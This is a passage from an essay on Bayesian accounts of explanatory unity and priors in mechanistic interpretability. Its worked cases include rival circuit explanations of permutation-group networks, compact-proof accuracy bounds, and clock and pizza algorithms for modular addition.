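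$$0.95 \times 0.926 - 0.05 \times 3.322 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits},$$

and that of the separate account is zero.

Both accounts give each word on its own a probability of ½, so their likelihoods differ only because of co-explanation. Each agreement multiplies the odds of the shared account by 1.9, and each mismatch divides them by 10. Ten agreements therefore multiply the odds by about 613, but nine agreements and a mismatch multiply them by only about 32. Even the larger factor supports a common source, not necessarily a shared head, since two heads that read the same mark would agree just as often.

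Co-explanation is thus one component of the log-likelihood, and the other is descriptiveness, which measures how well the explanation predicts each observation by itself. The split between them depends on how the researcher records the data. If the notebook lists the verb and whether the pronoun agreed with it, instead of the verb and the pronoun, the two entries are independent on the shared account (½ × 0.95 = 0.475). Co-explanation then falls to zero and descriptiveness rises by the same amount. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge this dependence. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* treats dependence of this kind as a reason to abandon the Bayesian measures, because any theory should unify logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well. That is a good reason not to give extra credit for co-explanation on top of the likelihood, but it doesn't undermine the odds, which are the same however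 the researcher records the data.

### Myrvold's account and Lange's objection

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already argued that Bayesians need no special rule in favour of unified theories. According to Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), a hypothesis $h$ unifies two phenomena if they are more informative about each other given $h$ than they were on background knowledge $b$ alone. Let $S$ be the logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises the probability of $h$. Then it follows from Bayes' rule that

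$$S(h;\, e_1, e_2) = S(h;\, e_1) + S(h;\, e_2) + U(e_1, e_2;\, h),$$

where $U$ is the co-explanation given $h$ and $b$, minus the co-explanation given $b$ alone.

Myrvold's main example is the motion of the planets. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky and appears to move backwards every 2.14 years. In a sun-centred system, the backward motion happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, which it does every $1/(1 - 1/1.88) \approx 2.14$ years, so the first number determines the second. In a bare earth-centred system, the second number depends on how fast Mars moves round a small circle, the epicycle, which could have been any speed. Neither number favours either system by itself, but together they favour the sun-centred one.

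Ptolemy's actual system tied the epicycles to the sun's motion by stipulation, so it gets the same boost. Myrvold replies that it starts from a lower prior, because nothing in the bare system would lead anyone to expect the tie. *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) illustrates this with two identical records of ten coin tosses. The match favours the hypothesis that one coin was tossed and reported twice over the hypothesis that there were two coins, by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. It gives the same boost to the hypothesis that there were two coins whose results happened to match. But that hypothesis began 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the boost only makes the two equally probable.

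Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure is sometimes too easy to satisfy and sometimes too hard. It is too easy, he argued, because a theory that merely conjoins two unrelated theories, or stipulates a coincidence, can gain as much support as a real explanation. Myrvold's reply about priors addresses the coincidences. Myrvold accepts that conjoined theories can gain support, but denies that support has to come from explanation.

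The other half of the objection matters more for circuits. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, discusses Lange's example of a patient with a rash and pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs. Lupus could cause both, or flu could have caused the pleuritis and an unrelated condition, Bloom's syndrome, the rash. Once a doctor assumes lupus, learning about the rash does not make the pleuritis any more likely. The lupus hypothesis therefore has a co-explanation of zero, just like its rival, even though it is more unified. Blanchard attributes its advantage to a higher prior probability. If lupus, flu and Bloom's syndrome each have a probability of 1 percent, and the last two are independent, the pair has a probability of 0.01 percent, so lupus is 100 times more probable before the symptoms are considered.

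As with lupus, a fully specified circuit that predicts every verb and pronoun with certainty has a co-explanation of $\log_2 1 = 0$, however many parts the two computations share. Unity can then make the circuit more credible only through the prior, and Blanchard's hundredfold advantage does not automatically carry over, because it depends on the assumption that lupus is as probable as flu alone. In the toy, let each of the four heads in layer 2 be equally likely to carry the verb's mark. If training assigned the pronoun's mark to a head at random, "the first head carries both" and "the first head carries the verb's mark and the second carries the pronoun's" would each have a probability of 1/16, so unity would give no advantage. If training reused the same head 70 percent of the time, the probabilities would be 0.175 and 0.025, a ratio of seven to one in favor of the shared head. The value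 of unity in a circuit therefore depends on how often networks reuse their parts, which can't be worked out by thinking about explanation in general.

### Why conspiracy theories score well

A conspiracy theory might attribute a bank failure, a plane crash and an election result to one secret group. Each event then becomes informative about the others, and the theory often also accounts for odd details that the official story leaves out. Wojtowicz and DeDeo conclude that such theories do unusually well on both co-explanation and descriptiveness. But as contrary evidence comes in, the theory needs more plotters and a larger cover-up, and each addition lowers its prior. If the links between events add 20 bits of support and the extra suppositions subtract 30, the theory's odds relative to the official story fall by a factor of about a thousand. Some conspiracies are real, so it is reasonable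 to value connections between events, provided the suppositions needed to make them are counted too.

Somebody could build a circuit explanation in the same way, with one master head that controls twenty behaviours and a special exception for every ablation that fails to show it. Such an account can be tested fairly, because a unifying claim implies predictions that could turn out to be false. With twenty behaviours, the master-head account implies something about each of the 190 pairs.

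Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue in *Unification and Surprise* that finding a unified theory raises its credibility only if there was good reason to doubt that any unified theory would fit the data. Conspiracy theories fail this condition, because an inventive person can connect almost any set of events. Shared components in circuits may fail it too. Suppose a network has 100 attention heads, and two circuits use 10 each. If the circuits were unrelated random selections, they would still share at least one head about 67 percent of the time. An overlap of one head is therefore not surprising, but an overlap of six would be. Very general job descriptions have the same problem. Nearly every attention head "moves information", so uniting two behaviours under that description is not much of a finding.

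### Parsimony needs a subject matter

The philosopher Elliott Sober has long argued that parsimony counts as evidence only given assumptions about the subject matter. Sober's main case is evolutionary biology, where researchers often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest changes. Suppose two species share a trait that arises in one lineage in a thousand. A single origin in a common ancestor is then roughly a thousand times as probable as two separate origins. If the trait arises in half of lineages, a single origin is only about twice as probable. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that when some lineages change much faster than others, choosing the tree with the fewest changes can give the wrong tree, and that more data make the error more certain.

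Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to tell when simpler, more unified, or less ad hoc theories*, defend unity on weaker assumptions. They argue that a model which uses the same adjustable parameters for several bodies of data has fewer opportunities to fit noise, so it tends to predict new data better. Forster later suggested, in *Discussion: Unification and predictive accuracy*, that this is also the clearest way to understand the virtue Myrvold had described. But like the information criteria, this argument applies more readily to fitted curves than to rival circuits.

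For circuits, then, the assumptions about subject matter have to come from what researchers already accept about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write this background theory as $B$ and use it in both the prior, $P(E \mid B)$, and the description length, $|E|_B$, which assumes a reader who already knows $B$.

The length of an explanation also depends on which mechanisms are already known, which is easy to overlook because counting bits looks objective. Suppose one account of a behaviour takes 200 bits to state from scratch and a rival takes 150. If the main mechanism in the first account is already in a catalogue of 64 known mechanisms, a researcher can name it in 6 bits. With another 30 bits for the details, the first account now takes 36 bits and is much shorter than its rival, though nothing about the network has changed. A 6-bit name is the right length for a mechanism that turns up in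 about one case in 64, so the name lengths in a catalogue are in effect guesses about how often each mechanism occurs. If the mechanism really turned up in one case in 4,096, its name should take 12 bits. A catalogue that records only what researchers happen to have studied will make familiar explanations look simpler than they should.

### A prior from other networks

Suppose a researcher finds a small, faithful circuit for some behaviour. If the network uses one compact mechanism, the search would find such a circuit with probability 0.9. If the network uses several redundant mechanisms, the search would still find one with probability 0.6, because it can succeed by picking out one mechanism and missing the rest. Suppose also that in earlier cases, 80 percent of networks turned out to have a compact mechanism. Then

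$$P(\text{compact} \mid \text{circuit found}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86.$$

If only 30 percent of earlier networks had one, the same discovery gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.39.$$

Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what they had found, because the discovery multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while the two prior odds differ by a factor of more than 9.

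Repeating the search would not help much, since it would tend to find the same circuit. A better plan is to ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.1 if the mechanism is compact and 0.7 if there are redundant mechanisms. If the behaviour disappears, the two researchers' probabilities that the mechanism is compact rise to 0.95 and 0.66. If it survives, they fall to 0.46 and 0.08, so even the optimist should doubt that the mechanism is compact. The prior therefore matters most when both hypotheses predict the only available evidence fairly well.

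### How the record can mislead

The 80 percent in this example came from earlier cases, which researchers mostly know about from publications. If 40 of 100 searches involve a compact mechanism, and researchers publish 90 percent of those cases and 15 percent of the rest, the literature will contain 36 cases with a compact mechanism and 9 without. A reader would infer a rate of 80 percent when the true rate is 40 percent. With the true rate as the prior, the posterior in the example falls from 0.86 to 0.5.

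These publication rates are invented, but they reflect a familiar pressure, because a clean diagram of five heads makes a better paper than a report that forty heads each contributed a little. Researchers may also introduce selection before any search by choosing behaviours that look likely to have a neat explanation. A register of attempted searches, including the failures, would show how much to correct the published cases for selective publication, but it would not correct for the choice of behaviours.

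Another danger is that earlier explanations share a method. Hu and colleagues emphasise that findings about mechanisms depend on the measurements behind them. Patching results, for instance, can change with the way the researcher corrupts the input and with the score used to measure the effect. Suppose that ten published studies all report compact circuits. Let each report have a probability of 0.9 if compact mechanisms are common and 0.3 if they are rare. If the reports were independent, they would favour "common" by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. Now allow a 10 percent chance that the shared method reports a compact circuit whatever the network contains. The ratio becomes

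$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1} \approx 4.1.$$

An eleventh study with the same method would barely change this figure. Testing the method on networks whose mechanism is already known would change it far more, as would a study using an entirely different method.

The choice of unit can spread through a literature in the same way. If every earlier study looked for attention heads, the accepted explanations will consist of attention heads, and researchers will tend to expect more of them. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis in its own right. They give the example of independently trained sparse autoencoders, which may find different individual features that span much the same larger subspaces. A background theory about subspaces would then be safer than one about features.

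Finally, the earlier networks may be too unlike the new one. A researcher who is only 40 percent confident that a large language model resembles the small networks behind the 80 percent figure, and who would otherwise expect a compact mechanism 30 percent of the time, should use a prior of $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. An accepted circuit in one model might also be decent evidence about the algorithm in another but poor evidence about how many heads carry it out. According to Hu and colleagues, some circuit algorithms have stayed fairly stable across training and across models of different sizes even when the components that carry them out have changed. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the search for representations and algorithms that recur across many models has had mixed results so far.

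### When a repair is ad hoc

Background theory also decides which repairs to an explanation are respectable. Schindler's test counts an added hypothesis $H$ as ad hoc if neither the explanation $E$ nor the background supports it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the test into a measure, the degree of ad hocness:

$$P(H) - P(H \mid E, B).$$

Consider again the backup head that a defender of the marking account adds after a failed ablation. Suppose the probability of a backup is 0.1 before considering $E$ or $B$. If nothing accepted about networks suggests backups, and the marking account includes only one head, the probability given $E$ and $B$ might be 0.02, so the repair scores 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. Once researchers have repeatedly seen later components compensate for ablated heads, that probability might be 0.4. The score is then 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the same repair is no longer ad hoc.

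The formula has some minor problems. It is hard to say what $P(H)$ means without any background. Also, if $E$ and $B$ are irrelevant to an addition, the addition scores zero, so it isn't ad hoc by the formula, although it is by the verbal test.

When a background theory makes backups plausible, a defender of a circuit explanation could dismiss every ablation that fails to destroy the behaviour by appealing to a backup that nobody has found. Such a repair is good only if it leads to a new prediction. If the defender names the backup head, the repaired explanation predicts that ablating it along with the original head will destroy the behaviour, which a researcher can check.

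### What general laws would add

Expectations based on published circuits are distorted by the flaws in those publications. Laws linking a network's design, data and training to the mechanisms it acquires would be less affected by those flaws. Suppose theory and controlled experiments showed that switching off random units during training makes a network keep redundant mechanisms 70 percent of the time. The prior for a compact mechanism in any network trained that way would then be 0.3, regardless of how tidy the best-known circuits were. Finding the small circuit in the worked example would raise that probability only to 0.39.

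No law of this kind exists yet for circuits in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that there are often no principles for which circuits a network is likely to contain or how they relate across contexts. They compare much current work to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved. Other kinds of laws exist. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* collects evidence for an emerging "learning mechanics", including simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly and scaling laws that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data.

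Most of these results concern coarse averages. A scaling law can predict a network's overall error quite well without showing whether one head or three carry the plural mark, since either arrangement could give the same error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes its subject as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and expects the two to support each other. It also warns that laws suited to realistic networks will probably break down in many small or handcrafted cases. This would limit the use of such laws as background for circuit explanations, because researchers can check circuits most thoroughly in small networks.

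## Rival explanations of networks that multiply permutations

Networks that combine permutations are small enough to examine neuron by neuron, yet two teams that trained them in the same way published conflicting explanations of how they work. A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards in five numbered slots. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The shuffles and this rule for combining them form the group $S_5$. The network receives two shuffles, $x$ and $y$, and has to pick out $xy$, the shuffle that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$.

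There are $120^2 = 14{,}400$ possible questions, and training uses about 40 percent of them. The network first memorises these and only much later starts to answer the others correctly. It has one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = b(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big].$$

Neuron $i$ has one number, $l_i(x)$, for each possible $x$ and another, $r_i(y)$, for each possible $y$. It adds the two, and the ReLU function replaces a negative total with zero. The output weight $u_i(z)$ determines how much the neuron's activity raises or lowers the score of answer $z$, which also includes a fixed bias $b(z)$. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

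### Odd and even

Part of the mechanism is simple enough to work out by hand. Every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. Let $s$ be $+1$ for an even shuffle and $-1$ for an odd one. Then $s(xy) = s(x)s(y)$, just as the product of two negative numbers is positive. Two neurons and a bias can compute this:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = s(z)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}[s(x) - s(y)] - \mathrm{ReLU}[s(y) - s(x)]\big).$$

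| $x$ | $y$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Bracket | Answers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | odd |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | odd |

Neither neuron alone determines whether the product is even or odd. If the first is inactive, the product is even in two of the three remaining cases and odd in the third. Together the two neurons do determine it, which cuts the candidates from 120 to 60. Everyone who has studied these networks agrees on this circuit, apart from some duplicate neurons. They disagree about how the other neurons select the right answer from the 60.

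### Matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element $x$ so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. For shuffles, the obvious choice is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. Each of these matrices leaves unchanged the direction in which all five coordinates are equal. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it does not break up any further. $S_5$ has six useful irreducible representations, including the sign representation, whose matrices are 1 × 1.

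On their account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ and multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$. It then scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $z$. For the standard representation, this trace is the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same slot, minus one. The right answer scores 4 because all five cards match, while a wrong answer scores at most 2 because two different shuffles always send at least two cards to different slots.

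The evidence came mainly from one network. Traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in its scores. The input weights lay almost entirely in 17 of the 120 available directions, one for the sign and 16 for the 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons processed the sign, 119 processed the standard representation, and two never fired. Only 11 percent of the variance in the standard neurons' activity came from the part that matched the product $\rho(xy)$. Deleting that part still raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

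The weak point in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was the matrix multiplication. They worked out how ReLU neurons multiply two signs and expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but they did not show how.

### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication beyond the sign circuit. They noticed that each neuron's input weights took only a few distinct values, and that these values grouped the shuffles by coset. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave the card in slot 5 where it is form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each slot in which the card from slot 5 can end up.

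One of their examples shows how a neuron can use such blocks. Suppose $y$ moves the card in slot 5 to slot $m$, and $x$ moves whatever is in slot $k$ to slot 1. The neuron's input weights are

$$l(x) = 6 - 2k, \qquad r(y) = 2m - 6,$$

so their sum is $2(m - k)$. This is zero exactly when $m = k$, and in that case the card travels from slot 5 to slot 1. If $m$ is 4 and $k$ is 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. The card does not reach slot 1, and the output weights lower the scores of all the answers that would put it there. If $m$ is less than $k$, the sum is negative and the ReLU hides it, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. With a pair of neurons for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final slot, the network could find the product by elimination, since only the right answer would escape every penalty.

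Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the shuffles of six cards. For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Deleting the neurons that did not show this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

They also pointed out that a network that eliminates by cosets would produce much of the evidence for matrices. The trace counts the cards that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same slot, which equals the number of cosets of this kind that $xy$ and $z$ share. Scores that correlate with the trace therefore do little to separate the two accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their paper on explanatory virtues with this dispute.

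The intervention tests were no more decisive. When Stander and colleagues exchanged the left and right input weights, accuracy fell to 1 percent. Reversing the sign of either set reduced it to zero, while reversing both did no harm. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix account could not explain. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets. Yet accuracy was 4 percent after the exchange, 0 after one sign reversal and 99.7 percent after both, and the absolute value again lowered the loss. Since these results can appear without a coset mechanism, they are poor evidence for one.

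### One scale for all the neurons

Wu and colleagues kept both sets of observations and looked for structure in how each neuron used its representation. For the standard representation, they found five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The matrices $\rho(x)$ only ever move these vectors onto one another, much as turning a square by 90 degrees moves its corners. Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of the vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and all the neurons in a circuit share a further vector, $a$. Up to scaling, the weights are

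$$l(x) = b^\top \rho(x)\, a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top \rho(y)\, b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top \rho(z)\, b'.$$

The vector $a$ acts as a scale that gives each slot a number, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. If those numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, one of the 25 neurons is exactly the example from Stander and colleagues. Let $\pi = x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ be the shuffle that results from undoing $y$, doing $z$ and undoing $x$. It leaves every card in place only if $z$ is the right answer. Adding up all 25 neurons, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer, gives answer $z$ a penalty of

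$$\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\alpha_{\pi(m)} - \alpha_m\big].$$

Every term is zero for the right answer, but a wrong answer moves at least one card up the scale, so its penalty is positive. The penalty is 2 if $\pi$ swaps slots 1 and 2, and 8 if it swaps slots 1 and 5. The right answer therefore wins by at least 2, whatever $x$ and $y$ are.

The shared scale is essential. When $\pi$ swaps slots 1 and 2, only $\mathrm{ReLU}[\alpha_2 - \alpha_1]$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}[\alpha_1 - \alpha_2]$ can be positive, and on a single scale one of them must be. If the two neurons used different scales, both terms could be zero and the wrong answer would tie with the right one. The formula also explains the odd result with the absolute value. Whenever one card moves up the scale, others move down by the same total, so replacing the ReLU with an absolute value doubles every penalty.

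The form above implies both earlier findings about single neurons. Each neuron uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and its input weights are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any input weights with both properties must have this form. But they replaced each team's view of how the neurons work together.

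### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested this account with compact proofs, the method that did well in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ratings. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. A program applies the explanation to the network's weights to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only make it lower. A record of the program's run is a mathematical proof of the bound, and a faster program gives a shorter proof. A program can also produce a valid bound without any explanation, either by always returning zero or by brute force, which tries every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should let a program come close to the exact accuracy in less time than brute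 force takes.

Gross and colleagues first used explanations to guarantee accuracy with less computation on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Brute force took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. A program that used a little of the explanation took $2^{25}$, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95 percent. One that used all of it took $2^{21}$ but guaranteed only 70 percent, because it used the worst case for every detail the explanation left out.

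For the permutation networks, the program has four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one in the idealised network. Since the penalties depend only on $\pi$, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, and checking one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it uses the weights to calculate the most that the real network could lose from this margin.
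4. It counts the pairs for which the possible loss is smaller than the margin. On those pairs, the real network must be right.

If the margin were 2 and the possible loss were below 2 for 13,000 of the 14,400 pairs, the program would guarantee an accuracy of about 90 percent.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, about three times faster than brute force, which took 2.20 seconds. The speedup matters as a measure of how much the explanation compresses. For 45 of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them. The matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box, gave no useful bound either.

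The bound of zero is limited evidence against the coset account. The account specifies which permutations share a value but not what the values are, so the program had to assume unfavorable ones. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or that someone translated it badly into a program.

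### The other 55 networks

Of the 100 networks, 45 departed visibly from the third account. In some, the vector $a$ varied from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no corresponding neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that the neurons present approximate the full sum, as a few sample points can approximate an integral, but they do not claim to understand these networks.

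The remaining 55 fitted the account, and their average bound was 91.7 percent. The average over all 100 was 50.4 percent, which is about 0.55 × 91.7, so the bounds of the 45 that did not fit must have averaged close to zero. About ten networks must have fitted on inspection but missed the 95 percent mark. The account may be right for those ten, and their weights merely noisy.

All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had reported, so those more modest claims held more widely than the unified account, which was true of only about half. The proportion also depends on the group. Under the same kind of inspection, 48 percent of networks trained on $S_4$ and 78 percent of those trained on $A_5$, the group of even shuffles of five cards, did not fit the account. For a new network trained in the same way, a reasonable starting probability that the account holds is therefore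 about 0.55 for $S_5$ but only 0.22 for $A_5$. These priors are unusually good because Wu and colleagues counted every network they trained in these experiments, including the ones they could not explain.

### What unity added

For the input weights of a single neuron, the third account is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations combined, so joining them adds no support. The high bounds came from new claims about how the neurons fit together: the neurons share one scale, every pair of vectors is present with equal weight, and the input weights determine the output weights. An account that made the same claims without mentioning either earlier team would have had the same bounds.

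Unity did help with a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. They trained 50 networks on $S_5$ and recorded which representations each one learned. They had expected representations with smaller matrices to be more common, but the networks learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard, although both have 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the smallest set of vectors that each representation permutes, which is five for the standard and ten for the sign-standard. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, so the standard representation takes 25 of the 128 neurons and the sign-standard takes 100.

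Ranking the representations by this number gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and no network learned it. The fit isn't perfect, because some networks learned a five-dimensional representation that would need 144 neurons, more than the layer has. They presumably used an incomplete set of neurons.

This explanation needs both earlier ideas, since the representation determines which sets of vectors are possible and the cosets determine how large those sets are. In these networks, the size of the matrices predicted poorly what training would produce, and the number of neurons predicted it better. This is modest evidence that training favours simple mechanisms, in the sense of circuits with few neurons, because it comes from only six representations of one group.

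### Does a short proof identify the mechanism?

A guarantee about accuracy concerns only outputs, but the third step of the program also compares the real network's weights with the idealised ones. A high bound therefore means the two sets of weights are close enough for the explanation to account for the network's success.

Even so, the same weights can be described in more than one way. Wu and colleagues show that each circuit's score amounts to multiplying the entries of $\rho(\pi)$ by a fixed table of numbers and adding the results. The trace is the special case in which the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One researcher could therefore say that the network computes a weighted trace, and another that it eliminates slots, while agreeing on every weight. They would disagree if the first claimed that the network computes the ordinary trace, because that gives every swap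 the same value, whereas the scale in the example penalises one swap by 2 and another by 8.

A lower loss does not settle which explanation is right either, because both groups achieved one. Wu and colleagues found that the idealised weights gave a lower loss than the learned ones in the networks that fitted their account. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier lowered the loss by 70 percent by replacing neurons with exact matrix entries.

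The running time also leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the fitting procedure several times on each network and kept the version with the best bound. This would exaggerate the explanation's success under an ordinary measure of fit, but not here, because every bound is valid however the researcher found the explanation. However, the same approach gave no meaningful guarantee about loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as on which answer it gives.

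A mathematical proof gives independent support to part of the account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (or, where the matrices are complex, to that representation and its mirror image). The neuron's weights take the same kind of form as in Wu and colleagues' formula, with the output weights matched to the input weights. The proof makes that part of the account much more credible than observing many similar-looking networks could. But it assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and that training covers every pair. It also doesn't show that the vectors form a finite set, and for groups like $S_5$, where the order of the shuffles matters, He and colleagues don't fully explain how the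 neurons combine.

Gross and colleagues ran into the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models even in their small transformers. They approximated several matrices that the attention head multiplies together, with only a small error in each. These errors largely cancelled in the real network, but the program had to allow for the worst case, which was so much larger than the actual error that the bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, even a correct explanation of a large network could yield a bound of zero.

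## Addition in small networks and in language models

Chughtai and colleagues based their matrix account of permutation networks on an earlier explanation of modular addition, a simpler task in which the count restarts from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Researchers have since extended that explanation to other small networks, to related tasks and to language models with billions of parameters. Its history shows how much evidence an accepted explanation of one network provides about another.

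### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and like the permutation networks, the transformer memorised those pairs long before it could answer the rest. According to their explanation, the finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

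The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. The number $a$ sits at an angle of $30a$ degrees, and the network stores the two coordinates of that point, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, with $w = 30°$. It can then find the point for the sum without ever handling an angle directly, because

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

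For 8 + 6, the two points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would shrink to about 0.0015. Using several circles with different step sizes makes the lead larger. Suppose a second clock moves 150 degrees per hour instead of 30. Neighbours on the first clock are far apart on the second, and when the network adds the two sets of scores, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, whose step sizes, called frequencies, were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full turn.

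A sum of five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly worsened performance. Removing everything except these five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

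Nanda and colleagues also found that the network never generalised without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or some similar pressure. They think the circular solution displaced the memorised one because it needs smaller weights. In this case training seems to have favoured the simpler mechanism, at least if simplicity is measured by the size of the weights.

The formulas require the network to multiply coordinates. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present in the neurons' activity, but they did not fully show how attention and ReLU neurons produced them. The matrix account of permutation networks later had the same gap.

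### Adding points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. This made multiplication harder for the second network, because its attention could only add the two numbers' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them). Both networks learned addition modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network added angles, which they named the clock algorithm, and that the second used a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

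The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. Let their angles be $x$ and $y$, with average $m$ and half-difference $h$, so that $x = m + h$ and $y = m - h$. In the sum $\cos(m+h) + \cos(m-h)$, the terms containing $\sin h$ cancel and leave $2\cos m\cos h$. The sines work the same way, so the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\left(\cos\frac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\frac{x+y}{2}\right).$$

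The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. Four pairs on the 12-hour clock that all add up to 2 show the effect:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 |

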